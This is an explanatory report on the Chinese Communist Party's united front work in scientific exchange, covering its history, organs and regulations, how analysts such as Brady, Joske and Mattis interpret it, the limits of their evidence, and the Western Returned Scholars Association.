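# Chinese united front work in foreign scientific and technology exchange, and its possible reach into AI safety dialogues

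## What united front work is and who carries it out

United front work is the Chinese Communist Party's effort to win over, organise, use or neutralise people and groups outside the Party. It grew out of wartime alliances and is now an ordinary branch of Party administration, with a department in Beijing, written regulations and offices in many universities. The people it concerns include scientists, Chinese students abroad and, in practice, foreign citizens of Chinese descent.

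Several overlapping Party bodies may take an interest when a Chinese scientist or scientific association meets foreign colleagues to discuss, say, chip design or the safety of AI systems. Which bodies get involved, and what they want from the meeting, depends on who the scientist is, who employs them and which bodies have noticed the meeting. The Party has published a surprising amount of information about this.

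### From Lenin's alliances to the "Great United Front"

The idea of a united front came to China from the Russian revolutionaries. Lenin's version was a temporary alliance with friends and lesser enemies to defeat a greater one, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's United Front Work*. The Bolsheviks practised it in 1917 with smaller socialist factions, and once in power they pressed it on the young Chinese Communist Party. *Holding Sway*, ChinaFile's investigation of the united front bureaucracy, describes two alliances between the Chinese Communists and the much larger Kuomintang (the Nationalists). The first lasted for most of the 1920s, until the Nationalists turned on the Communists in the spring of 1927. The second, against Japan, began in 1936.

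In an essay of October 1939, Mao Zedong wrote that the united front and armed struggle were the Party's two basic weapons, and that the Party was the warrior who wielded them. Party tradition counts all three as "magic weapons". The American analyst Peter Mattis (2025), in *The Malign Influence of the People's Republic of China*, testimony to a Senate committee, treats this as doctrine the Party still follows and points out that Xi Jinping's early reforms of the Party, the army and the united front match Mao's three weapons. The Australian researcher Alex Joske (2023), in *China's Global Influence and Interference Activities*, explains that by the united front Mao meant the alliance as a whole, though the weapon is often misread as the United Front Work Department (UFWD), the Party department that coordinates the work.

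After 1949 the Party no longer needed allies against a rival army. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *A Weapon Without War* (2018), it kept the united front to bind every social class to its rule, and created an advisory assembly, the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), as the united front's formal institution. Mao lost interest after 1956 and preferred class struggle. Deng Xiaoping revived overseas work in 1977. His formula was to unite those who will unite, neutralise those who can be neutralised, and split the enemy camp, which explains the word "neutralise" in the definition.

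*Harnessing the People* (Yu 2026) traces how the list of targets then grew. A conference in 1979 confirmed eight groups, including "upper-class" overseas Chinese. Two years later there were ten, and in 2000 Jiang Zemin added students to a list of twelve. The purpose also changed. In the first years of reform, officials wanted money from overseas Chinese. Later the slogan became "attracting talent and luring knowledge", because the leadership had come to see economic and technological strength as the main field of international struggle. Before that slogan took hold, the State Scientific and Technological Commission, forerunner of today's science ministry, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent people to a UFWD forum on overseas work in January 1986, according to Sinopsis' *The Central United Front Work Leading Small Group*.

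Xi raised the status of united front work. On 18–20 May 2015 the Party held a Central United Front Work Conference, where Xi gave the main speech, which Xi'an Jiaotong University's *中央统战工作会议精神学习材料* reprints for its staff to study. The twenty earlier conferences had only "national" rather than "central" rank, as Mattis and Joske explain in War on the Rocks. Xi's theme was the "Great United Front", a phrase already in use in the 1990s. It means that the whole Party is responsible for united front work, with Party committees leading, the UFWD coordinating and every other agency doing its share. At the next such conference, in July 2022, Xi argued that an unsettled international environment had made the work more important. *完整、准确、全面贯彻落实关于做好新时代党的统一战线工作的重要思想* (Xi 2024), published under Xi's name in the Party journal *Qiushi*, lists firmer "ideological and political guidance" of non-Party intellectuals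 among the achievements of the period.

### The organs

A member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership, chairs the CPPCC and oversees all united front work. Wang Huning took over that role in March 2023. The Central United Front Work Leading Small Group, a committee of senior officials from many agencies, sits below the Standing Committee. The Politburo approved it in July 2015, but Mao had headed a forerunner in 1939 and Xi Jinping's father, Xi Zhongxun, another in 1986. In 2016 the new group sent out fourteen inspection teams with officials from 28 agencies, and one team concentrated on universities. The effort was huge by the standards of united front work. It may also be a sign of weakness, since Sinopsis notes that Party leaders have complained since at least 1950 that officials are reluctant to do this work.

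The UFWD hosts the small group's office and does the daily work. It advises the Party's Central Committee, drafts policy, identifies and trains promising people outside the Party, proposes them for posts, and checks on lower levels. Party committees in provinces, cities and counties have their own united front departments, as do those of many universities. The UFWD's bureaus cover different areas, such as private business, religion, Tibet, Xinjiang and overseas Chinese. The bureau for non-Party intellectuals is the relevant one for scientists. It also oversees the Western Returned Scholars Association, the national association of Chinese who studied abroad.

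The department's daily work extends well beyond foreign interference. ChinaFile reviewed about 2,500 procurement notices and related documents from January 2018 to May 2023 and found local united front offices paying for rural roads, tea sets, snow-sports equipment and surveillance cameras outside places of worship. They also bought databases, including a platform on which a Beijing district spent 1.4 million renminbi in 2019 to record people's family ties, degrees, job changes and performance. A secret 1940 UFWD instruction had told cadres to keep similar written records on each notable figure, down to habits, finances and "changes in thought". Procurement notices are good evidence of what officials wanted to buy, but they don't show whether the records are useful. Gerry Groot, a historian of the united front, told ChinaFile that the department struggles to find people who serve its interests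 for long, partly because contact with it can discredit them in their own communities.

The CPPCC is the public face of the system. It has more than 2,160 members at national level and, by Mattis's count, another 680,000 in provincial and local bodies. It advises but does not legislate. At least 60 per cent of members must come from outside the Party. The united front departments nominate them, and the Party committee at the same level approves the list. A scientist with a CPPCC seat has therefore gone through political selection. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission goes further and describes delegates as proxies for Party interests simply because they take part, but a seat alone does not prove this. Members do receive the Party's line at their annual meeting, but there are over half a million of them, and membership is weak evidence of what any one person does at a conference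 abroad. Groot, writing for the Lowy Institute, stresses that the institutions that watch and influence people also consult and represent them, and thinks this is why the arrangement works as well as it does.

Eight small legal parties belong to the same structure. They accept Communist leadership, take part in consultation and do not compete for power. The UFWD vets their members, and Party committees help them with staff, money and offices. One of them, the Jiusan Society, recruits mainly among scientists and engineers, so it appears fairly often on the CVs of Chinese academics.

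### The 2018 reorganisation

Until 2018, the main agency for dealing with people of Chinese origin abroad was the Overseas Chinese Affairs Office, a government rather than Party body under the State Council, China's cabinet. Its work overlapped with that of the UFWD and the foreign ministry, and Party inspectors had criticized its political leadership in 2016. In March 2018 the Party announced that the UFWD would absorb the office and the state agency for religious affairs, and take charge of the ethnic affairs commission. Groot (2018) wrote in *The Rise and Rise of the United Front Work Department under Xi* that this ended much of the pretence that Party and government were separate in these fields.

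In *Reorganizing the United Front Work Department*, Joske (2019) reconstructed the department's new structure from job titles and scattered press notices, because the Party published no full chart. By October 2018 the department had grown from nine bureaus to twelve. The new Ninth Bureau took over general overseas Chinese affairs, with divisions for world regions, and the Tenth took over media, education and culture. Dozens of officials who had served abroad transferred from the old Overseas Chinese Affairs Office. The foreign ministry lost its lead on overseas Chinese policy, and the department gained more influence over the consuls who handle it. Friendship work with overseas associations went to the All-China Federation of Returned Overseas Chinese, a people's organisation, which is a mass body that represents a social group under Party leadership.

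The Overseas Chinese Affairs Office's name remained in use. In April 2018 Xu Yousheng still reported to the national legislature as the office's director, and the American translation of his *Report to the State Council on Work to Protect the Rights* (Xu, 2018) includes a translator's note that the office was subordinate to the UFWD. By 2021 Xu was appearing in public as a vice minister of the department. A foreign scientist who meets someone from an "overseas Chinese affairs office" today is very probably meeting a united front official.

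### What the regulations tell officials to do

The Party issued trial regulations on united front work in 2015 and a revised version on 21 December 2020, which it published on 5 January 2021. The regulations are Party rules that bind Party organisations, and have 61 articles. Southeast University placed the full text at the start of *东南大学两级党委理论学习中心组学习资料汇编* (2021), a study pack for its Party committees. Northwest A&F University received an order from the province's education authorities to study the regulations, and passed it on to its Party branches and the members of its united front leading group in *关于学习宣传和贯彻落实新修订《中国共产党统一战线工作条例》的通知* (2021).

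Article 5 lists the twelve categories of people. Three of them cover most scientists with foreign ties: intellectuals outside the Party, people who are studying abroad or have returned, and overseas Chinese with their relatives. The twelfth is a catch-all for others whom the Party needs to contact and unite. The work is meant to concentrate on "representative figures", people with achievements and standing. All targets are by definition outside the Party, so a Chinese scientist who is a Party member is formally not a target. The Party has more direct ways to instruct its members.

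Article 17 makes workplace Party committees responsible for united front work with intellectuals outside the Party. In universities and research institutes, the focus is on holders of senior academic titles, leaders of research fields, key technical staff and anyone in middle management or above. The committee is to strengthen their "ideological guidance", help them play a useful role and bring them into united front activities. Article 10 requires universities and institutes with a lot of united front work to have a dedicated office for it. The rest must assign the work to an existing office.

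Article 18 covers returnees and students still abroad. Officials are to unite them widely, serve them warmly, guide them and put their abilities to use. The Western Returned Scholars Association is the Party's "bridge" to them. Every province is to have a similar organisation, and universities and institutes with many returnees may form their own.

Under Article 40, officials are to treat universities and research institutes as important places to find and train future representative figures, and to look among people who have studied abroad. Under Article 48, they are to monitor the political conduct, thinking, integrity and major personal changes of those who have gained that status, and above all their stance on "major questions of principle". This monitoring applies to people the Party has chosen, not to every scientist in the country, though it must often be unclear whether someone has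 been chosen or is still being considered.

Articles 37 and 38 cover overseas work. Officials are to increase love for the motherland among Chinese citizens and students abroad, along with their understanding of the Party and identification with it. They are to encourage overseas Chinese to join in China's modernisation, "pool" their wisdom, oppose Taiwanese independence and help create a favourable international environment. Under Article 38, officials are also to teach overseas Chinese to obey the laws of the country they live in and contribute to its development. The term used here, *huaqiao*, formally means Chinese citizens who live abroad, but the Asan Forum's *How Beijing Thinks About Overseas Chinese and Foreign Influence* finds that Chinese policy writing mostly ignores the difference between them and foreign citizens of Chinese descent.

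No article orders anyone to obtain foreign technology. The passages on modernisation and pooled wisdom come closest, and an official could read them broadly enough to include it. Foreign scientists with no Chinese ancestry hardly appear, except as the other party in "friendship" and "exchange". So for a typical scientific meeting the written aims are fairly modest: keep the Chinese participants loyal, interest any overseas Chinese participants in helping China, and leave the foreigners well disposed towards China.

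The regulations require local Party committees to report on united front work to the level above every year, and compliance counts in the appraisal of leading officials. Officials who need to show activity therefore have reason to describe a conference or a friendly visit as united front work, whatever the guests understood it to be. Such reports are evidence of an official's interest, but much weaker evidence of what the guests did.

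### The department, the system and their neighbours

The UFWD is one department within the united front system, the much larger set of Party, state and nominally civic bodies that do united front work. The Strategist's *The party speaks for you* (2020) puts their number in the dozens, and according to Mattis the work goes on wherever the Party is present. Mattis's examples of bodies that do united front work, or whose Party committees have a department for it, include the education ministry, a steel company and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A scientific body can therefore do united front work without answering to the UFWD. Describing a body as "part of the system" can also reveal very little about it, and analysts disagree over how widely to apply the description.

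Several neighbouring bodies have business with foreigners and are easy to confuse with the UFWD:

- The International Liaison Department is the Party's diplomatic arm. It deals with more than 600 foreign parties and organisations, and it began as a bureau of the UFWD before becoming separate in 1951.
- The foreign ministry conducts relations between states. It has followed the UFWD's lead on overseas Chinese affairs since 2018, and UFWD officials serve in many of its embassies.
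- The Ministry of Science and Technology handles government research policy and scientific cooperation with other governments. A science official's interest in a foreign laboratory may have nothing to do with the united front.
- The Ministry of State Security is the main civilian intelligence service. Joske regards its work as separate from united front work but deliberately entwined with it.

As evidence for that last point, Joske cites Zhou Enlai's 1939 remark about "nestling intelligence in the united front" and modern intelligence officers who posed as UFWD officials. The testimony describes the modern cases without names or dates and leaves the details to Joske's book *Spies and Lies*. The Party rejects this account. Xinhua's *CPC united front work transparent, open* (2021) reports that Xu Yousheng, at a press conference in August 2021, called united front work transparent and open and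 dismissed talk of "infiltration". The published regulations give his claim some support as a description of doctrine, but it is harder to accept as a description of practice, since Joske notes that UFWD officials sometimes travel abroad as staff of a friendship association that the department runs.

Yu describes how united front officials usually approach overseas community groups. They choose a group, make contact, invite its leaders to China and build support over months or years. They make requests later, and ask for more if the group goes along. Mattis adds that sponsored trips let officials assess visitors in person. Both accounts draw mostly on diaspora politics, and it is unclear how well they apply to scientists, who have their own reasons to travel and keep in touch.

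The question is most delicate for Track II dialogues, which are policy meetings between non-officials of different countries, such as professors, retired diplomats and think-tank staff. Meetings that serving officials join in a private capacity are called Track 1.5. Participants can try out ideas without committing any government, then report what they heard to officials. Those on the Chinese side usually work for a state university or institute, so the united front body closest to the dialogue is likely to be their employer's Party committee, which has duties under Article 17. The UFWD in Beijing may never hear of the meeting. However, bodies with ties to Chinese intelligence run some policy dialogues themselves.

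## How Brady, Joske and other analysts read the system

Much of the English-language research on united front work abroad comes from a small group of people who read Chinese official sources and match them with names and events in other countries. The best known are Alex Joske, Peter Mattis and Anne-Marie Brady, a political scientist at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. All three hold that the Party runs an organised effort to influence people abroad, though they differ on what it includes. They also borrow from one another, so their agreement does not amount to three independent findings. Mattis's 2025 testimony draws on Joske's 2020 report, Brady's 2020 paper uses Joske's count of joint publications, and one of her co-authors, Jichang Lulu, interviewed Joske about his report.

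### Brady's map of a campaign

In *Magic Weapons*, Brady (2017) argues that China uses much the same methods everywhere to shape foreign politics, and that these efforts expanded greatly under Xi. From Party speeches and policies she builds a template with four parts: guiding overseas Chinese communities, winning over influential foreigners, spreading the Party's message through media and think tanks, and building an economic bloc through the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. She then looks for examples of each in New Zealand's politics, business and media. New Zealand was a natural test case because Chinese diplomats had held up their country's relations with it as a model for other Western states.

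Besides the UFWD, the map includes the Ministry of State Security, military intelligence, state-owned companies and the planning commission that leads the Belt and Road. In a journal version, *New Zealand and the CCP's "Magic Weapons"* (2018), Brady groups the whole range of political influence activities under united front work. This is defensible, because a mayor who meets a friendly investor, a sister-city delegation and a media executive in the same month may be dealing with one policy that several agencies carry out. But including so many agencies makes the map less useful for working out which one is behind a particular meeting.

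Brady's sources are mostly public: Chinese-language news, the websites of community associations, photographs of politicians at their events, company records and election returns. She also uses the accounts of two former Chinese diplomats and a leaked Canadian intelligence report from 1997. For political donations, she used the Electoral Commission's lists from 2007 to 2017 and kept only donors she found to be members of a united front-related organisation or closely connected with the Party. She can show from this that such donors exist, but not that they gave more than other businesspeople or for different reasons. Brady also found that most of the recorded money went to the National Party while it governed, and that donations shifted to Labour where National looked likely to lose, as in Auckland's 2016 mayoral race. That pattern fits donors who prefer to support likely winners at least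 as well as it fits a plan from Beijing.

Brady's best-known case concerns a National Party MP who had spent fifteen years in the Chinese military's intelligence sector and admitted leaving this out of his applications for residency and jobs. He had also taken part in New Zealand's Track II diplomacy since 2006. He told journalists that he was a Communist Party member but had not been active since he left China in 1994. Brady reconstructed his career partly from an interview in a Chinese magazine and a CV prepared for Chinese officials. There is strong evidence that he hid a relevant past, which a parliament has good reason to care about, but this does not show that anyone in Beijing gave him instructions after he was elected.

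According to Brady, such instructions are hard to find because the Party prefers to "guide" overseas Chinese communities rather than be seen to lead them, and its officials consider it the greatest success when people act of their own accord. Officials also relay instructions to Chinese media at "update meetings", where nothing is written down. The Overseas Chinese Affairs Office held one with Chinese-language media in Auckland in June 2017. If Brady is right, the lack of a written order proves little. But her account is hard to refute, because support for China may look the same from outside whether or not the Party has guided it.

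Brady's evidence for the effects of this work is weaker. New Zealand's government made only muted remarks in 2015 and 2016 about Chinese military building in the South China Sea, and Brady treats this as a telling example of Chinese influence. She compares it with 1989, when New Zealand condemned the crackdown in Beijing although China was already its fourth-largest trading partner. By 2017 China was the second-largest, and the foreign minister of the period credited trade with China for getting the country through the 2008 financial crisis. The government had commercial reasons to keep quiet whether or not anyone had tried to influence its members. Brady herself writes that Beijing did not have to apply pressure, since successive governments in Wellington had courted it.

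Brady's paper changed the debate in New Zealand. She later recalled that the country's security service had spent much of the previous decade on counter-terrorism, and that people had not discussed Chinese political interference in public.

Brady turned from politics to technology in July 2020 with *Holding a Pen in One Hand, Gripping a Gun in the Other*. Brady, Lulu and Pheloung (2020) argue that the Chinese military gets useful expertise through ordinary academic and business links, and that a small country with good science is an easy place to find it. They accept that most scientific partnerships between New Zealand and China are benign. The evidence is more solid than in the earlier paper, because much of it concerns ownership, supervision and publication. A Chinese state-owned carmaker bought half of the aircraft manufacturer Pacific Aerospace in 2014 and based a cargo drone on one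 of its designs. In 2017 Chinese media described the drone as suitable for military supply. A computer scientist at Massey University supervised at least seven doctoral students from the National University of Defence Technology, a military institution, and all five who had graduated went to work at military universities.

Other parts of the paper are less well supported. The authors count 70 joint papers between New Zealand scientists and military-linked Chinese universities from 1998 to 2020, against 1,779 for the United States over a slightly longer period. They divide each figure by the country's number of universities and get about eight papers per university in New Zealand and one in the United States. But the American total of 1,200 universities includes many that do little research, so the comparison makes New Zealand look more exposed than it probably is. The authors also concede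 that open sources don't settle the administrative status of one military robotics laboratory, and rely instead on its closeness to the institute where Massey's collaborators worked.

Four formal complaints from academics and universities followed, according to the University of Canterbury's *Conclusion of review into published article Holding a Pen in One Hand* (2020). Times Higher Education's *China influence case tests academic freedom in New Zealand* reported that the complainants alleged "manifest errors of fact and misleading inferences". The university's review cleared Brady that December. The paper is limited as a study of the united front, though, because the aircraft deal and the doctoral supervision can both be explained without it. The united front has a small part in the paper, chiefly through alumni associations that are described as drawing former students and staff into both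 military modernisation and political work.

### Joske's route from Beijing outwards

Joske's *The party speaks for you* (2020), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, examines the united front bureaucracy. In The Strategist, Joske explains the claim behind the title: the Party asserts a right to speak for ethnic minorities, religious believers, businesspeople, scientists and others, and draws legitimacy from doing so. This is how it manages political representation inside China. Joske argues that when the same united front bodies organise people abroad, the Party exports part of its political system and could gain undue influence over who speaks for ethnic Chinese citizens of other countries.

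Unlike Brady, Joske starts with the system's leaders in Beijing and works outwards to its agencies, platforms, front organisations and targets, as he explains in Sinopsis' June 2020 interview *Decoding united front work from Australia to Europe*. He uses organisation charts, job titles, official notices and registrations. He had previously worked in the other direction, starting with ethnic Chinese community groups that were active in politics. The new approach unexpectedly led him to find that the system officially targets employees of multinational companies, and that in 2016 the UFWD had set up a bureau for urban professionals, a category that includes them. Senior executives at the accounting firm Deloitte's Chinese business had received seats in bodies such as the CPPCC. A researcher who began with political scandals abroad would probably have missed this.

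Joske is also careful not to claim more than a document proves. He found 26 WeChat accounts that belonged to nine overseas media companies but were registered to a subsidiary of China News Service, a news agency under the UFWD. In the interview he says nobody has yet proved that the agency secretly ran those companies, though many readers would conclude this from the registrations.

The two researchers also separate intelligence from united front work differently. Brady and colleagues call gathering intelligence and running agents a core activity of the UFWD. Joske keeps the two apart, and so has to concede that some of the worst cases of political interference by people with united front posts may turn out to trace back to intelligence agencies. If so, investigators relying on a list of united front posts would have found the right people but linked them to the wrong agency. *How China's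 united front system works overseas*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly describes the system as a liaison and amplifier for many other Chinese organisations, while agencies outside it do influence work of their own.

Joske's approach also has a weak point. In his 2023 testimony, he defines "united front figures" as people who operate at the direction or guidance of the system. "Guidance" is a loose word, and researchers can usually see only that someone holds a post. Readers can easily assume from the post alone that the guidance has taken place.

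### From a tie to an effect

Brady, Joske and Mattis all make the same series of inferences. A person or group has a tie to a united front body, which suggests that the body directs them. Under that direction they act, for example by organising a rally or recommending a colleague for a job, and the act affects a decision, a public debate or the spread of a technology. Each step needs its own evidence. Open sources document many ties and a fair number of acts, but they rarely show that a united front body directed those acts. Effects are the hardest to establish because governments and universities have many reasons for what they do.

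One example in Joske's testimony comes closer than most to showing official direction, because it includes a tie to officials, specific help from them and a matching act. United front bodies gave the Association of Wenzhou PhDs USA the names of people it might sign up, and the association went on to help the Chinese government look for recruits among scientists in America. Supplying names is not the same as ordering the association to act, however, and the testimony gives no figure for how many scientists it recruited.

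It matters a great deal what sort of tie a researcher has found, and the terms subordination, tasking and affiliation mark the differences.

*Subordination* means that a united front organ runs or supervises a body, as with China News Service. A charter naming the supervising organ or an official list of subordinate units establishes it. Subordination shows who has the authority to give the body orders and choose its leaders, but not that the organ gave any particular order. It does not extend to everyone who attends the body's events or does business with it.

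*Tasking* means that a united front organ gave a person or body a job or payment. The evidence is a contract, a written order or a court record. This evidence is directly relevant to the second step in the chain, but only for that job. For example, a contract to host a dinner for visiting officials is not evidence of who passed on a laboratory's data three years later.

*Affiliation* is a weaker tie, such as membership, an honorary title, a meeting or official praise. An association's website or a group photograph is enough to establish it, so researchers using open sources find many affiliations. United front officials also collect them in large numbers. A writer affiliated with the Party school in Nanjing, cited in The Asan Forum, says the city's branch of the All-China Federation of Returned Overseas Chinese keeps in contact with 60 overseas groups and more than 1,260 people, whom it selects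 for political reliability, wealth and influence. Being on such a list shows that an official thought someone worth knowing, but not what that person thought of the official.

Mattis tries to get from affiliation to direction by adding signs together. Mattis thinks outsiders can learn the Party's aims, organisations and actions, but finds it much harder to know the motives of the people who deal with it. For community organisations he suggests six indicators that the leaders are working for the Party:

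- officers join united front delegations or conferences in China, sometimes with an advisory post
- the group is in contact with the embassy or consulate, whose staff come to its events
- its goals and its leaders' remarks match the Party's narratives
- its activities tend to amplify those narratives
- it speaks up for the Party at moments the Party considers critical
- it hosts visiting Party or state officials

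He adds that a sudden change in a group's spending, or a switch from traditional to simplified Chinese characters, can be another sign. In his view, no single sign is enough, but together they are strongly suggestive. He also believes that most members of such groups probably don't know about the connection.

The list is a sensible guide to the leaders of a hometown association that suddenly takes up foreign policy, but it works badly for scientific societies. A society for scientific exchange with China will send delegations there, host officials and talk to the embassy's science staff because that is its purpose, so its normal work would show three of the six signs. Public support for the Party at a critical moment would be a much stronger sign, because few scientific societies have any professional reason to offer it.

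Mattis himself sometimes relies on less evidence. As an example of how the united front system cultivates universities, he cites a dialogue of Chinese and American university presidents in Chicago in September 2024, where the keynote speaker was a CPPCC member and the Party secretary of a Beijing university. The speaker did hold both posts, but a university's Party secretary is an obvious person to send to a meeting of university leaders. His testimony contains no evidence that a united front body planned the event or set its agenda.

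He also lists people who had held posts in overseas Chinese associations and were convicted or charged in American technology cases. One man who pleaded guilty in 2019 to stealing trade secrets worth more than $1 billion had been president of a Chinese association at the California Institute of Technology and had won a Chinese government award for students abroad. Mattis considers the risk in such cases foreseeable. Judging that would require knowing how many former presidents of student associations and winners of the award never stole anything. The man admitted the theft, but the association and the award may have had nothing to do with it.

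### A hypothetical dialogue

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how much the kind of evidence matters. Suppose that 1,000 people take part in dialogues, that a united front organ has tasked 20 of them (2 per cent), and that 90 per cent of those 20 hold a united front title, such as a CPPCC seat or a place on the council of a returnees' association. Prominent Chinese scientists get such titles easily, so suppose that 60 per cent of the other 980 hold one too.

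Now an observer learns that a participant has a title. Of the 606 participants with titles, 18 are tasked and 588 are not, so the chance that this participant is tasked rises from 2 per cent to about 3 per cent. The title adds little because it is also common among participants who are not tasked, though it feels like strong evidence because nearly all the tasked have one.

Suppose instead that the observer finds a document, such as a contract or an order, that appears to assign the participant a task. Such documents rarely surface, so researchers find one for only 20 per cent of participants who were tasked. They also find one for 0.1 per cent of the rest, perhaps because two people share a name or an official wrote up a plan that was never carried out.

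| Evidence | Among the 20 tasked | Among the 980 others | Chance that a person with it is tasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| United front title | 18 | 588 | about 3% |
| Document that appears to show tasking | 4 | about 1 | about 80% |

Bayes' theorem gives the chance that someone who shows a piece of evidence is tasked as *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*), where *p* is the share of people who are tasked, *a* is the share of tasked people who show the evidence, and *b* is the share of other people who show it. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is 1.5 for the title and 200 for the document.

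These results depend on the assumptions. If only 10 per cent of the untasked held titles, a title would raise the chance of being tasked to about 16 per cent, which might justify a closer look. If researchers misread documents more often, for example by mistranslating contracts, so that 1 per cent of the untasked seemed to have one, a document would raise the chance to only about 29 per cent. The lack of a document doesn't clear anybody either, since researchers can find none for 16 of the 20 tasked people. Among all those without a document, the chance of being tasked is 1.6 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the whole group.

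The same arithmetic applies to Mattis's indicators. If the six signs were independent and each as informative as the title, they would raise the chance that someone is tasked from 2 per cent to about 19 per cent. But they are not independent, because a person who holds a title also gets the invitation to Beijing and meets the consul at the reception, so the later signs partly repeat the first. Nobody knows the true share of tasked people in any real dialogue, and in some it may well be zero.

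### Is the term too broad to be useful?

The term "united front work" may explain little if every Party agency does it and even a dance troupe can be one of its groups. In *What should Australia do about… the influence of United Front work?*, a brief for the Australian policy institute China Matters, Dirk van der Kley argues that when the whole Party is responsible for united front work, it is hard to tell which attempts at influence belong to it. An Australian who wants to do business in Fujian may join a group with UFWD links because it offers introductions to officials there. Van der Kley judges that most members join such groups out of personal interest, not as agents of the Party. Applying the label to all of them casts suspicion on people who were only looking for business or social contacts.

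Van der Kley also argues that united front work was a "dismal failure" in shaping Australian federal policy, as almost every major decision had gone against Beijing. By his account, Australians who lobbied for better relations mostly did so because it suited their organisations or they thought it was in the national interest. He does not dismiss the danger, though. In 2019 he interviewed more than 30 people who said the Party had intimidated them, only three of whom had reported it to the authorities. But he attributes direct intimidation to the security ministries and notes that coercion is not a main function of the UFWD. On this view, the broad label draws attention to community groups and away from the agencies that do the most harm. He thinks governments should look at all Party interference together, whichever agency is behind it.

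The Asan Forum article adds that the blurring helps Beijing, because governments find it hard to separate harmful groups from harmless ones without treating everyone as an enemy, and so hesitate to act. It stresses that even in a group with proven united front links, not every member is an agent. It also reports a defence by Chen Yiping, a scholar at Jinan University, which is under UFWD leadership. Chen accepts that the united front exists to keep the Party in power and shape foreign policy, but denies that it aims to turn overseas Chinese into agents. As evidence, Chen and his co-authors quote the head of a hometown association in Singapore, who says that Beijing makes no explicit political demands. The article replies that influence mostly works without demands, through favours and the amplification of friendly voices. That is plausible, but it leaves open what evidence could show that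 an association friendly to Beijing was not under its influence.

Joske responds to the charge of breadth by saying that the Party itself made the system broad. The Party gave the system its own leadership and written rules, and a researcher who studied only the UFWD, or only the scandals, would miss much of what the system does, including technology transfer. In the Sinopsis interview, he adds that open and legal activity often prepares the way for interference or espionage, so governments need to understand that activity to deal with either threat. They can also identify a network before anyone in it breaks the law. To address suspicion of ordinary people, Joske asks governments to choose their language carefully and support the communities that united front work affects. Mattis wants the protection of civil liberties to carry as much weight as national security.

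This is a good defence of studying the whole system, but a much weaker one of judging the individuals who turn up in the results. An accurate chart of a bureaucracy can still be poor evidence about someone who once accepted an honorary title from it. Mattis's practical proposals partly address this problem. He asks the American government to publish simple criteria for refusing visas to Chinese scholars and to tell the inviting institutions which criterion applied. He also prefers prosecutions to quiet administrative measures, because a trial forces officials to commit themselves and put some of their evidence on the record.

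## The Western Returned Scholars Association

The Western Returned Scholars Association (WRSA), the national association for returnees, states in its own published introduction that the UFWD manages it. This makes it the clearest case of subordination among the organisations that foreign scientists are likely to meet.

### From alumni club to Party body

The association began in Beijing in October 1913 as a club for men who had returned from Western universities. Its founders and early members included the diplomat Wellington Koo, the railway engineer Zhan Tianyou and the educator Cai Yuanpei. Its Chinese name still means roughly "European and American alumni association". According to the association's own earlier official introduction, which the united front department of Ocean University of China has posted online, it sought the Party's leadership after 1949, gave money for the Korean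 War and urged Chinese scholars abroad to return. It stopped work during the Cultural Revolution and resumed in 1982, when it began to send teams of people who had studied overseas to help local economies.

In 2003 the association added a second name, the Overseas-educated Scholars Association of China. The Party leadership wanted it to be a "bridge" to students and scholars overseas, to help the Party and government in their work with them, and to be a "warm home". Xi spoke at its centenary in October 2013, and in August 2016 the General Office of the Party's Central Committee issued opinions on how to strengthen it.

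Chinascope's *European and American Alumni Associations Serve the Party* takes its summary of those opinions from the Epoch Times, a newspaper that Falun Gong practitioners founded and that strongly opposes the Party. By this account, the association's first task was to build and maintain a database of returnees. It was also to form a think tank and use returnees in "civil diplomacy", including for the Belt and Road Initiative. The source is weak, but the summary is close to the association's public description of its purpose.

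Membership has grown quickly. *Western Returned Scholars Association delegation visits USCI*, an undated page from the University of Southern California's U.S.-China Institute, puts it at over 40,000. Chinascope reported in August 2020 that the association's website gave a figure of 220,000. A later introduction by the association, dating from between October 2023 and June 2026, gives about 340,000 individual members in more than 1,400 organisations. Of these, 31 are at provincial level, 15 are in the largest cities below that level, 240 are in prefectures, and more than 670 are in universities and research institutes. Some of the remaining 450 or so are probably district branches.

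The number of organisations may not have grown as fast as it seems. The earlier introduction lists only 42 local organisations but doesn't mention university branches, so the two totals probably count different things. The membership figures are easier to compare, and they show an increase of more than half in at most six years.

### Who supervises and leads it

The Chinese and English versions of the earlier introduction differ on who leads the association. The Chinese version says that the Central Secretariat, which handles the daily business of the Party's top leadership, leads it and that the UFWD manages it on the Secretariat's behalf (*daiguan*). The English version mentions only the UFWD's "guidance". The later introduction mentions neither body and describes the association as a people's organisation under Party leadership with a "united front nature". A foreign partner who relied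 on the earlier English version or the later introduction would get a somewhat weaker impression of the relationship than a reader of the earlier Chinese version.

There is no sign that the supervision has loosened. At the association's 110th anniversary celebration in October 2023, UFWD head Shi Taifeng read out a letter from Xi. Xinhua's *Xi calls on returned scholars association to pool talent, strengths for development* (2023) reported that Xi asked the association to rally talent from around the world for the cause of "the Party and the country". He told it to continue as a talent pool serving the nation, a think tank, and a force in people-to-people diplomacy. Xi also hoped that overseas students and scholars would keep an open mind and promote mutual learning between China and other countries. At the same gathering, Wang Huning asked the association to bring overseas students and scholars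 closer to the Party.

The association's second national congress met in Beijing on 1 and 2 June 2026 and elected its ninth council. Yang Zhen, a vice-chairman of the CPPCC, succeeded Ding Zhongli as president. Earlier presidents include the bridge engineer Mao Yisheng and the chemist Lu Jiaxi. The new vice-presidents include the president of Nanjing University, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *TAN Zhemin Elected Vice President of the 9th Council* (2026), and a dean at Beihang University in Beijing who studies space physics. A third is Zhang Weihong, according to Northwestern Polytechnical University's *NPU Academician Zhang Weihong Elected Vice President of the 9th Council* (2026). All three are academicians, a title for the country's most senior scientists.

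Wang met the new leadership on 2 June. Xinhua's *Top political adviser urges greater role for overseas students, scholars* (2026) reports that Wang told the association to uphold the Party's leadership and to guide people who have studied abroad to remember their mission of serving the country. Wang linked this to the five-year plan for 2026–30 and asked Party committees at every level to support the association's work.

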